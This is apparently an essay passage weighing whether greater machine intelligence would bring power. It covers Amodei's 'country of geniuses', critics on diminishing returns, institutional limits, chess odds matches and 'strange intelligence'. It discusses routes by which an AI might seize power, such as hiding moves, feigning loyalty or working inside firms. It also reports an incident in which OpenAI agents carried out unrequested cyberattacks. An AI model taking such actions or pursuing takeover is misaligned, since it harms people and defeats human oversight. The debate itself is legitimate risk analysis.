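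Amodei had given an answer in a footnote to the 2024 essay. He expects that powerful AI will probably build even more powerful AI, but that this will have a smaller effect than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will determine the pace of science outside AI. So he allows that AI may keep improving, but assumes that after a certain point further improvement stops making much difference.

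The critics reply that *K*, everything besides intelligence, isn't fixed, because intelligence can produce more of it. Human-like robots might run experiments at least ten times as fast as people, and molecule-sized machines, if possible, might remove the bottleneck almost completely. Amodei's own account of biology seems to support this, since the discoveries he considers most important are tools that overcame a shortage of data. He may confine the argument to biology because he knows it best, as he describes himself as only an informed amateur in economic development.

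One critic expects that energy production could grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if AI beats the top human experts in 2027 and whoever is in charge then goes as fast as possible. The sunlight that reaches the earth is only about ten thousand times humanity's present energy use, so this would require vast construction in space within eight years. It is hard to see how anyone could be confident of that. But the critics' argument doesn't depend on it, because even a thousandfold increase would make Amodei's country far too small a picture.

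They also think Amodei mistakes the limits on human learning for limits on any mind. Every human brain weighs about three pounds and runs on about 20 watts, yet people differ greatly in how much they can work out from the same evidence. It would be a strange coincidence if the limit for all possible minds were just above the best human.

Some critics go too far, arguing that a mind that had the known laws of physics, which fit on a postcard, would use experiments mostly to reduce the computing it needed. As others have answered, the laws don't specify how things started. Even a mind that could simulate a dog atom by atom would first have to know what a dog is, and how a cell works depends on billions of years of accidents.

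Even if this answer is right, it could still be true that a much better mind would need far fewer experiments than people do, though it would need some. That would be enough to undermine Amodei's forecast, which assumes that scientists have to repeat experiments an "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't deduce. Nobody knows that number for a mind much better than a human one, because the only figures come from human laboratories.

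Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was friendlier to the January essay. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he considered it good in many respects, especially for readers who know the basics but haven't thought much about the subject. He complains that in a later essay Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### Whether the country comes first

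One critic finds the size of the country suspicious. Fifty million geniuses who think ten times as fast as people make a good film plot, because humanity could plausibly win. Humanity would be insignificant next to fifty trillion supergeniuses in the asteroid belt, thinking 10,000 times as fast. The critic asks why the decisive moment should come exactly when the problem is hard but manageable.

Defenders of the picture answer that a country of geniuses in a datacenter will very probably come before any superintelligence on the scale of the asteroid belt. Amodei's numbers follow roughly from the hardware that companies plan to build, and if powerful AI comes soon, there won't be enough chips for trillions of copies. If people lose control to the country of geniuses, they will never get the chance to manage the larger system. If the geniuses cooperate, they can help decide whether anyone should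 build it.

This seems right about the order of events, but it leaves out how long the country-of-geniuses stage would last. If AI stays near that level for ten years, governments have time to learn from mistakes and change the rules. If it stays there for three months, a plan for dealing with a country of geniuses covers only those three months. The defenders grant that a system that improved itself fast enough could skip the stage, though they expect many of the same safeguards to help against such a system.

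Another defence is that nobody has to build a massively superhuman AI. On this view, such a system would obviously be very dangerous, so Anthropic should stop well short of it and use less extreme systems to make the world safer. This could work for one careful company, but it does little to stop others from going further.

Amodei came closer to his critics on this point in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer and that developers must slow down so that safety work could keep up. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, explains that Amodei had argued in January that slowing down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on. Puel attributes the change to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks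 that nobody had asked for, and to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design the next generation of AI.

In 2024 Amodei dealt with self-improvement in a footnote. That footnote was about the pace of science outside AI and his new essay is about danger, so he hasn't strictly contradicted himself. But self-improvement, which might turn his country of geniuses into something else, is now one of his main reasons for slowing down. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the principles for legislation in Amodei's follow-up essay of 30 November include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a law would help keep the country at a size that people can deal with.

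The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this isn't enough. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports that the group now estimates an intelligence explosion will start in 2027. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for the group that making the risk very small will require many years of slowdown. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI to help them. Amodei still rejects a complete pause and believes it is possible to build AI safely.

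### What has happened to the pace of work

AI has advanced very quickly in work that needs only a computer. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that three years earlier AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. By the time he wrote, he said, some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing over almost all their coding to AI, and it was beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems.

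Both sides can cite this progress as evidence. The critics can ask why AI that improved so much in three years should slow down at the level of a genius. But marginal returns to intelligence would also predict this progress, since programming needs no laboratory and a programmer can usually find out within minutes whether the code runs. The progress doesn't show what happens when something outside the computer limits how fast the work can go.

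The record in biology is more mixed. As Amodei concedes, the mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists who applied their skills to biology over the last 30 years were quite successful, but didn't transform it as people had first hoped. Many biologists concluded that AI can analyse data better but can't produce more or better data. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has reduced that scepticism somewhat. It did much better than decades of careful physics modelling, and its creators won a Nobel Prize in 2024.

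Those 30 years look like the air force with too many pilots, and they are some evidence for Amodei's account of the near term. They are weaker evidence about what comes after. The AI in his forecast is a virtual biologist that designs experiments, runs them with robots and invents new methods, as well as analysing data that people have collected. Better ideas could also reduce the need for data, because a scientist who knew which hypothesis was right wouldn't need to test the others.

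Which kind of work an attack resembles matters a great deal for threat models. Breaking into a computer network is more like programming, because the attacker finds out almost immediately whether something worked. Puel reports that in September Amodei feared a swarm like OpenAI's could take control of the entire internet within six to twelve months. Developing a new weapon in a laboratory is more like biology, so a defender who expects the two to take the same time will be wrong about at least one of them.

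### What would settle the dispute

Laboratories could test part of the disagreement by giving successive generations of AI the same scientific question, data and equipment, then counting how many experiments each generation needs to find the answer. If the number falls steeply and keeps falling as models pass the best human scientists, the critics are right that human experience is a poor guide. If it levels off while the models keep improving at everything else, that would be strong evidence for diminishing returns.

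Old discoveries offer another test. Amodei argues that biologists could have found gene editing many years earlier. A model trained only on what people had written by 1990 could show whether a better mind could have had the idea by then. But later knowledge can easily slip into the training data, and there may be too little text from before 1990 to train a strong model. A more recent cut-off would provide more text but leave fewer discoveries to look for.

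As laboratories get more robots, it would also help to ask scientists every year how many of their ideas are waiting for an experiment. If the backlogs shrink, AI has begun to loosen the limits on its own usefulness, as both Amodei and his critics expect, and the remaining disagreement is about how fast this will happen. If the backlogs are still growing after several more generations of AI and a lot of new equipment, the critics' shorter timetables will look much less likely.

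## The view that smart people do not rule the world, and neither would a smart machine

Amodei and his critics disagree about how much a country of geniuses could do, but both expect it to be powerful. Other writers accept the picture of AI as a very clever person but doubt that it would be powerful, because very clever people usually have little power. Few heads of government have had anything like the doctorate in quantum chemistry that Angela Merkel earned before she governed Germany.

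Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, starts from a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone pointed out to Patel that by this definition Donald Trump would be the most intelligent person alive, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, and Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel grants that such people are very competent and clever, but nobody pictures a superintelligence as a more extreme version of Trump. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel suspects that extreme power may correlate even less with this skill than with height.

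This matters for threat models because companies mostly make AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, but denies that a system automatically gains them as it gets better at coding.

The objection often conflates three claims: that intelligence doesn't produce power, that extra intelligence produces less and less of it, and that power belongs to institutions regardless of who is clever. In their simplest form, the first two contradict each other, because the second assumes that intelligence produces some power. The three claims also need different evidence.

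### Why rulers are rarely geniuses

Even if intelligence helps people gain power, most rulers won't be geniuses. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence and power both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.3. Someone four standard deviations above average in power, a level that about one person in 30,000 reaches, would on average be 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 standard deviations above average in intelligence. That is an IQ of 118, and about one person in nine has an IQ at least that high.

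The intelligence of these powerful people varies around their average of 1.2 with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95, so only about one in 600 of them will also be four standard deviations above the population average in intelligence. That is still roughly fifty times the rate in the general population, so a genius could be fifty times as likely as other people to reach the top even though 599 out of 600 people there are not geniuses.

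The same arithmetic explains why brilliant physicists can be obscure. People four standard deviations above the mean in intelligence will average only 1.2 above it in power, which puts them ahead of about 88% of people but far from running a country.

If intelligence made no difference, rulers would on average be no smarter than anyone else, but Patel thinks they are smarter. One reader who replied to Patel suggested a better test, which is to ask whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. It is hard to imagine. The same reader asked whether Trump would achieve more with ten extra IQ points, and opinions differed. Another reader thought he would do worse, because a candidate who pauses to think looks weak on television.

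None of this proves that intelligence causes power. Rich parents can give a child both a good education and useful friends, which would produce a correlation between intelligence and power even if intelligence had no effect. But the lack of geniuses in high office is also only weak evidence against a causal effect.

### Beyond the human range

Extending the line upwards would be just as wrong. With a correlation of 0.3, a machine a hundred standard deviations above the average person in intelligence would be thirty above in power, but that number is meaningless. The most intelligent of eight billion people should be a little over six standard deviations above average, so there are no data beyond that point. IQ scores also only compare people with one another, so an "IQ of 1,000" doesn't correspond to any definite ability. The line might flatten just above the most intelligent human or turn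 sharply upwards, and we couldn't find out which by studying humans.

A trait can matter enormously and still explain little about who wins among people who are nearly equal in it. Some of Patel's readers think this is true of human intelligence. People are so alike that ambition, luck and family decide who gets to the top, and one reader suggests that the right comparison for a superintelligence is between humans and lions. (The evidence that the human range is fairly wide, which AI Impacts collected, weakens this reply somewhat.)

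People dominate other species without being better than them at everything. Slate Star Codex's review of *Human Compatible*, a book on AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans. Yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it.

Maciej Ceglowski's *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk given at a web conference in Zagreb, uses animals to argue that greater intelligence does not guarantee control over the less intelligent. Stephen Hawking, for all his brilliance, could not have talked his cat into a carrier, and Ceglowski thinks an AI on a server would have the same difficulty because it too would have to get its way by talking. His other example is Australia's attempt in the 1930s to kill emus that were damaging farms, in which soldiers with machine guns gave up after the birds scattered.

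The cat and emu examples show how little a large advantage in intelligence may achieve in a single encounter, but they are less comforting over a longer period. People breed cats, neuter them, decide where they live, and get most of them into the carrier when they need a vet. Australians still decide how much of the country is farmland, even though the emus won a battle.

Humans gained this position together and over a very long time. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) attributes humans' power to transform the world to their cognitive abilities, used with the culture and technology they inherit and create. Ceglowski makes a similar point with the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, whose castaways include a brilliant professor but still can't build a boat. He says that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on an island, they would need centuries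 to make a microchip.

So the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't show that one clever newcomer could dominate everyone else. But an AI would start with most of what humanity has written down, though without the factories or the people who know how to run them.

### Clever people who don't want power

Many clever people never try to become powerful. Ceglowski says the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*. One of Patel's readers thinks Trump would never have wanted to be president if his IQ were thirty points higher.

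If so, the low correlation among humans partly reflects what clever people choose to do, and is weaker evidence of what they could do if they tried. It would be a poor guide to an AI with different aims. But this also removes a reason for alarm, because an AI might be no more interested in ruling than the roommate was, and then its abilities would hardly matter. Whether advanced AI would seek power depends on its training and goals, and we can't determine that from examples of human geniuses.

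Another reply is that Patel's second definition is too narrow, because convincing people takes intelligence too. Yudkowsky said much the same when he complained that people hear "intelligence" and think of Einstein. If the word includes charm, judgement of character and timing, then successful politicians are very intelligent, and the claim that smart people don't rule the world is mostly false.

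But under the broader definition, people who worry about AI can no longer conclude from a model's results in mathematics alone that it is becoming more intelligent in the sense that brings power. They also have to show that its social abilities are improving. This reply doesn't answer Patel's narrower complaint that training a system to code doesn't make it a politician.

### Problems that are too easy or too hard

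Richard Hanania, a political scientist by training, accepts that intelligence is useful but thinks its usefulness soon runs out. In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, he gives two reasons why this can happen. A problem may be so easy that more intelligence adds nothing, like working out 5 × 5, or so hard that more intelligence hardly helps, like predicting the size of the world economy in 2250. Someone with an IQ of 120 will make a more sensible prediction than someone with an IQ of 80, but Hanania isn't sure that 160 is any better than 120.

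Some aims may be out of reach at any level of intelligence. Hanania's example is making Xi Jinping resign, move to America and dream of playing cornerback for the Kansas City Chiefs. People overlook how common such aims are because they are fascinated by the narrow range of things that some humans can do and others can't, such as getting a degree or writing a great novel.

Amodei argues that the marginal returns to intelligence in biology depend on cells and clinical trials. Hanania applies a similar idea to conquest, where the obstacle is that societies are too complicated to model. The number of possible relationships grows faster than the number of people. Three guests at a party form three pairs, while six form fifteen, and the number of possible groups of any size roughly doubles with each new guest. A political system has millions of people. An AI could rehearse a takeover in a simulation,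 but checking the simulation against the real world would require the control it was trying to gain.

A superintelligent machine could also act without a plan, outwitting whoever was in its way at each step. Hanania replies that the steps get harder. Managing a few engineers doesn't prove it could manage a state, and the longer it takes, the more time people have to respond or build other AI systems against it. A sensible paperclip maximiser (an imagined AI that cares only about making paperclips) might therefore settle for making its company more efficient.

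Hanania described his confidence in all this as "pretty low" and asked readers to correct him. Many told him that he had imagined the AI working its way up through normal politics, when it might only need to destroy people or threaten to, which doesn't require a model of society. One reader pointed out that a driver can get from Los Angeles to New York without predicting what every other driver will do, and that a president can kill millions of people without understanding any of them. Hanania conceded that complexity now seemed the wrong way to think about the problem.

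He preferred an argument by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had considered an Einstein sped up a thousandfold. Pinker argued that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching through them a thousand times faster helps little. If each extra element in a theory doubles the number of candidates, a thousandfold speed-up extends the search to theories with only about ten more elements. Progress depends on knowing where to look, and that knowledge comes from experiments, which take time. Einstein also thought that only a world government could prevent humanity from destroying itself, and thinking faster might not have helped him bring one about.

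That is a good argument against speed alone, but a superintelligence might also be much better at knowing where to look. Hanania claims only that Pinker's argument might delay the danger.

Diminishing returns to intelligence are also specific to each task. A perfect player of noughts and crosses gains nothing from more intelligence, while a hedge fund might gain a lot. We could be reassured about takeover only if we knew that every route to it was blocked or too hard even for a much better mind. Someone trying to cause harm can choose the easiest route, unlike someone trying to bring democracy to China, who can't swap that goal for an easier one.

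### Power that belongs to institutions

Patel thinks people get power by having the authority and trust to make many others work with them. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him authority. He would lose most of his power on leaving office, though he would be just as smart. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about power because their designers meant them to reward strategic reasoning and little else.

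Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that nobody can control the world without workers, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would begin with none of them. In a discussion with readers, he considered an AI that wanted to build an army and had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. Almost anywhere in the developed world, it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise what they were making, and some would report it. On a deserted island, the AI would first have to build a port and an airport, and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make light weapons, but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war.

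One reader answered part of this with Amodei's point that people already work for others they have never met, and another added that Amazon warehouse staff follow a computer's instructions about what to pack. But as someone replied, it is hard to see how an AI would get from misdirected parcels and traffic jams to ruling the world.

Lee's obstacles are real for an AI that tries to build a rival to the state from nothing, but they are much weaker for one that works inside an organisation that already has the permits, the workforce and a good reason to build factories. Institutions can't keep an AI from power if they hand their decisions over to it. One of Patel's readers suggests a firm may be the easiest place for a superintelligence to gain power unchecked.

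Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people and organisations to keep control of most decisions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without becoming like a separate species. They divide the vague idea of intelligence into capability and power, and say that this distinction rebuts the notion that "human labor will be superfluous" in a world with superintelligent AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

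In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they later restated the core of their argument, that a long causal chain lies between better AI and its effects on society. Somebody has to turn a new method into a product, and then organisations have to adopt it. In the essay, they expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, human power has always come from tools as well as brains, and AI is one more tool for people to use.

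oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that slow arrival doesn't make a technology normal. AI may spread gradually at first and still end up very unlike electricity. The objection seems right as far as it goes, since a long chain delays the effects without limiting their final size. But decades of delay would matter a great deal to anyone trying to prevent a takeover, so the forecast is worth having even if the word "normal" is wrong.

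Institutions also frustrate their leaders. In The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, Adam Elkus borrows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction" for the many ways the world frustrates a plan. Putin had a dictator's control over a powerful state when he planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. But he depended on spies and officers who told him what he wanted to hear, and the plan failed. Elkus complains that in stories of AI doom only the humans face friction. But if an AI tried to manipulate people, some of them would manipulate it too, as Uber and Lyft drivers did when they banded together to trick the companies' software into raising fares.

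The example is also awkward for the view that institutions are what count, because Putin had as much institutional power as almost anyone alive, and it wasn't enough either. Elkus admits that friction doesn't decisively refute the doom scenarios. It makes those that require many steps less likely, because a plan with twenty steps, each 90% likely to work, succeeds only about 12% of the time unless the planner can recover from failures.

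The political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes a related point in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*. An engineer at a leading AI firm had suggested that advanced AI would bring clean water to struggling cities. Fukuyama answers that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more, the water authority's workers fear for their jobs, and in some cities armed gangs make money by reselling water. An AI might understand all this and still be unable to change it. This is a strong reason to doubt the more extravagant promises about AI, but less reason to be calm about the dangers, because a water system needs the cooperation of a whole city, while sabotage may need only a few people.

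### Clever nations

Patel still thinks intelligence matters. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who has argued that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well it does. The explanation is that intelligence also benefits other people, because smarter societies cooperate more, save more and can organise projects as complicated as making semiconductors. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and was buried in an unmarked grave, but Britain, which had many people like him, acquired a global empire.

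The national figures are weak evidence. The best-known collections are by the psychologist Richard Lynn and his co-authors, and critics object that many of the averages come from small or unrepresentative samples. For some countries the compilers had no test results and used figures from neighbouring countries. Good schools, food and health care also raise test scores, so wealth may produce high scores at least as much as the reverse.

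Another problem is that averages usually correlate more strongly than individual scores, because luck and personal circumstances cancel out over millions of people. If everyone's income depended slightly on their own IQ and otherwise on individual chance, the correlation between national averages would be close to 1 even without spillovers. To find spillovers, one has to check whether an extra IQ point in the national average goes with a larger rise in income than an extra point for one person does.

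Patel's main point does not depend on these data. No individual, however gifted, can make a microchip, but a society with many skilled people can. This makes the rest of his essay much less reassuring, since companies can run very large numbers of AIs. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", which would leave people with less power even if no single AI outwitted them.

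### Chess with missing pieces

In chess, unlike in politics, we can measure cleanly how far skill makes up for a lack of resources. The stronger player can start without one or more pieces, which is called playing at odds. With equal pieces, people now have almost no chance against the program Stockfish. According to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, it is rated over 800 points above the human record, which means odds of about a hundred to one in its favor.

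An extra knight used to be enough to cancel a chess program's advantage over a grandmaster. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, the grandmaster David Smerdon describes beating the program Komodo 5–1 with an extra knight. In March 2024 another grandmaster, David Navara, had the same advantage over Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, and won six games, lost two and drew two. But in December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, won only one game against Leela, lost six and drew seven. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the improvement to a new network that the developers had trained specially for odds games.

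The world's second-ranked player, Hikaru Nakamura, then lost 14–2 to Leela despite starting with an extra knight, according to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025). This was a good result for the time, since top-50 players had scored 4% in 80 earlier games against the same version, according to Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*. "I think I'm okay and then I'm not okay at all," Nakamura said. When he later played Leela with an extra rook, a viewer quoted in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) noticed his frustration at how the program avoided trades, which usually help the side with more pieces.

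Those were blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. People do much better with time to think. Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, had an hour per game plus thirty seconds a move, while Leela moved in a second or two. With an extra knight, Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five (quoted in Blass, 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*).

In November 2025, the chess engine Leela played 31 games in Jerusalem against people who had an extra rook and ninety minutes a game. Most of them were below master level or just above it. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. From these results, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that at this slow pace an extra rook makes an even match for a player rated about 2400, and an extra knight for a strong grandmaster rated about 2600. The best humans are rated around 2800, so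 they should still beat Leela with an extra knight in games this slow.

Even a little extra time makes a difference. In a blitz challenge described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela gave up its queen for only a knight. Masters and grandmasters did so badly that the organiser gave them an extra second per move. After that, one of them, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, beat Leela 20 to 14.

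According to a comment on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the odds versions of Leela do so well because they treat the opponent as a strong but fallible human, instead of playing the objectively best moves. The ordinary version of Stockfish chooses its moves as if the opponent will always find the best reply, and against perfect play a rook down is lost. In the post itself, titotal, rated only about 1100, played this version with an extra rook and needed some 20 games to get a draw and 30 more to win. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler adds that in odds games creating tension matters much more than finding the best move, and that the side with less material may even have to sacrifice more pawns to get a chance. In Jerusalem, no human won a game with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish.

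The results should worry anyone who assumes a large advantage in resources will be enough because it always has been. An extra knight was a safe advantage against a machine far stronger than any human. Within nine months it no longer was, mainly because the machine had learned how people make mistakes rather than because it had become stronger at chess in general. But general superiority alone had not been enough to overcome the extra knight, and people who had time to think kept much of their advantage.

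But we can't infer from chess how much power an AI could overcome in politics. Hanania's remark about simulation applies here, because a program that practises chess is playing the real game and can lose a million times without consequence. Leela's odds versions had also played over a million games against people by December 2025. An AI preparing to seize power would have no such supply of opponents, and one failed attempt might get it switched off. Chess also differs from politics in that both sides can see the whole board, and the human can't call in allies, change the rules or refuse to play.

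Some of the differences between chess and politics favour the machine. In politics it could hide its moves or pretend to be on the other side. It might find moves that nobody knew were possible, and its opponents couldn't choose to give themselves more time to think. There is also no agreed way to measure its disadvantage, so no one can say whether an AI without an army or legal rights, but with access to millions of computers, is like a chess player missing a knight or one with little more than a king.

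### Evidence that would move each side

Records from countries that tested their conscripts could show how closely intelligence at eighteen is related to holding high office thirty years later. They would be better evidence than stories about Stalin and Trevithick, though they would cover only the human range of intelligence.

Researchers could test this view on machines by giving successive generations of AI agents the same small budget in a supervised market or a realistic simulation, with people working against them, and measuring how much each generation controls at the end. If the amount keeps rising beyond what the best human competitors achieve, in slow contests as well as fast ones, Hanania's claim of diminishing returns will look doubtful. If newer models become far better at science but hardly any better at getting their way with reluctant people, Patel was right to separate the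 two abilities.

An easier way to test whether societies are too complicated to predict is to have models forecast elections, coups and negotiations alongside the best human forecasters. If the models' accuracy stops improving at about the human level while their other abilities grow, more intelligence probably doesn't help much with predicting such events.

Claims about institutions could be tested if companies, ministries and armies reported which decisions they let AI make without a person's approval, and how often they had successfully returned such decisions to people. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast would gain support if organisations kept people in charge even when it cost them money. If they routinely let AI hire staff, sign contracts and direct equipment, and found that they could no longer manage without it, the permits and suspicious workers Lee describes would offer little protection,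 however intelligent the AI was.

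## The view that machine intelligence has no human profile

Patel argues that training a system to write code doesn't make it a politician. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, similarly think that for nearly any pair of abilities, a machine can have one without the other. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", their term for a pattern of strengths and failures unlike any human's. If they are right, "a very smart person" is wrong even as a rough description of advanced AI. The word "smart" would lead people to expect abilities that the system lacks and to overlook some that it already has.

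### The argument against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject what they call the linear model, which places all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on one line from least to most intelligent. Chess programs and other "narrow" AI are below humans on this line, artificial general intelligence is level with them, and superintelligence is above them. Yudkowsky's drawing of the village idiot and Einstein uses such a line. Graphs of an intelligence explosion also depend on one, since they can't show intelligence rising exponentially unless the vertical axis measures a single quantity.

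They first object to the point on the line marked "human level". It keeps moving, because people thought of chess as a summit of human intellect until machines mastered it, and then decided that chess wasn't enough. It is also vague. To give a machine one overall score, someone would have to list every kind of mental task, decide how much each one counts and add up the results. Different reasonable weights might give the same system very different scores. And it isn't obvious why humans should be the standard, since apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they lack human skills such as spelling.

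Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that the line measures any real, unified thing. Making out the objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but there is no clear reason to group that ability with solving verbal puzzles. Leaving it out, though, would exclude much of what human minds do. So they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. By this definition humans aren't very general either. Almost all their plans would fail in the deep sea, and they can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

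A machine that was better than people at every task on the list would still rank above them however the tasks were weighted. This description is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a machine is much less likely than one with a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities, but the argument about weights can't establish that prediction about how AI will develop.

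In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argued against ranking intelligence on a single scale. He wrote that people imagine intelligence as if it were loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end and a genius near the loud end, which makes it easy to imagine turning up the volume. He objected that nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in the correct order. A squirrel, in his example, remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but is dim in other ways. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept and suggested thinking of AIs as artificial aliens.

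Kelly also claimed that minds face engineering trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each job worse than a specialist. This claim has held up poorly, since language models trained on fairly unselected web text soon overtook the specialised programs that had dominated many language tasks. There may still be trade-offs, but they haven't kept general systems from becoming very good at many things.

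Some people take the lack of a single scale as a reason not to worry. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty or virtue, and that comparing machines with people is therefore futile. One reader questioned the relevance of this, since the systems were plainly getting better at programming, writing and mathematics. The reader is right, because a bank whose computers are under attack doesn't need to know whether the attacker is intelligent overall.

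### Savants and strangers

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on "The Global Brain Argument", a forthcoming paper by the philosopher Susan Schneider. Schneider calls an AI a savant system if it far exceeds humans in some abilities and falls well below them in others, and she includes chatbots such as ChatGPT. On the usual view, AI reaches general intelligence when it behaves just like a normal person on ordinary mental tasks. A chatbot could meet that standard only if its developers improved its weak abilities and "dumbed down" its strong ones. Nobody has a reason to weaken the strong ones, so AI may never go through a stage of being much like a person. Anyone waiting for that stage as a warning that superintelligence is near could be caught off guard.

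Schneider's warning would hold even if intelligence did lie on one scale, because a machine could pass the human level overall with a very different mix of abilities from ours. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that intelligence has a highest level or an overall human level.

They also want a better word than "savant", which has a history as a stereotype of autistic people. They call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it thinks like "us", and strange otherwise. A dog's intelligence, for example, is more familiar than an octopus's. An intelligence can be familiar outwardly, in what it does, or inwardly, in how it does it. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, checks only outward familiarity. Language models can be very familiar outwardly because they learned from human writing, and this probably makes their odd failures more surprising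 than a chess program's.

Programs that label photographs show how a strange intelligence can fail. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, and the program will confidently give it the wrong label. Some critics concluded that such programs understand nothing. But Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. (Go programs far stronger than any human have blind spots too.)

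They draw two conclusions for testing. A bizarre failure on one or a few tasks doesn't show that a system lacks general ability. An excellent result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that it has the other abilities a person with that result would have. The first conclusion could excuse any failure if they didn't limit it to a small range of tasks. A system that failed at many unrelated tasks would be less general by their own definition.

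### Why the inference works for people

People routinely make the inference that Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against, and among humans it is usually sensible. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers now often measure this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between the people tested. This sum typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Psychologists call it *g*, for general intelligence. It predicts school results and job performance, though psychologists still argue about whether it is a single thing in the brain or only a summary of many overlapping processes.

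People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so an employer who learns that a stranger is excellent at algebra can reasonably expect the stranger to understand a contract. This correlation comes from comparing people, who have similar brains and had to learn many of the same things in childhood. It doesn't apply to something outside that group. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone alive, but it can't read a contract.

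A language model can do far more than a calculator, but its abilities also depend on what its developers trained it to do. Developers use reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that scores well more likely, so they need a way to score each attempt. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests many thousands of times a day, but it can't quickly check whether a research idea deserves a year's work. A company could therefore push a model's mathematics far past the human level while its judgement about research improves much less. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, reports that agents have made progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but that AI research involves much more than such tasks.

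### The profile of late 2026

The best models of late 2026 are much better than most people at mathematics. OpenAI reports in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. Astra also helped prove new theorems. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186.

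The same announcement compares Astra with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on dozens of tests, and the gains are very uneven.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning to act in unfamiliar environments | 7.8% | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| ExploitBench | Turning known software flaws into attacks | 78.5% | 100% |
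| ExploitGym | Turning known software flaws into attacks | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
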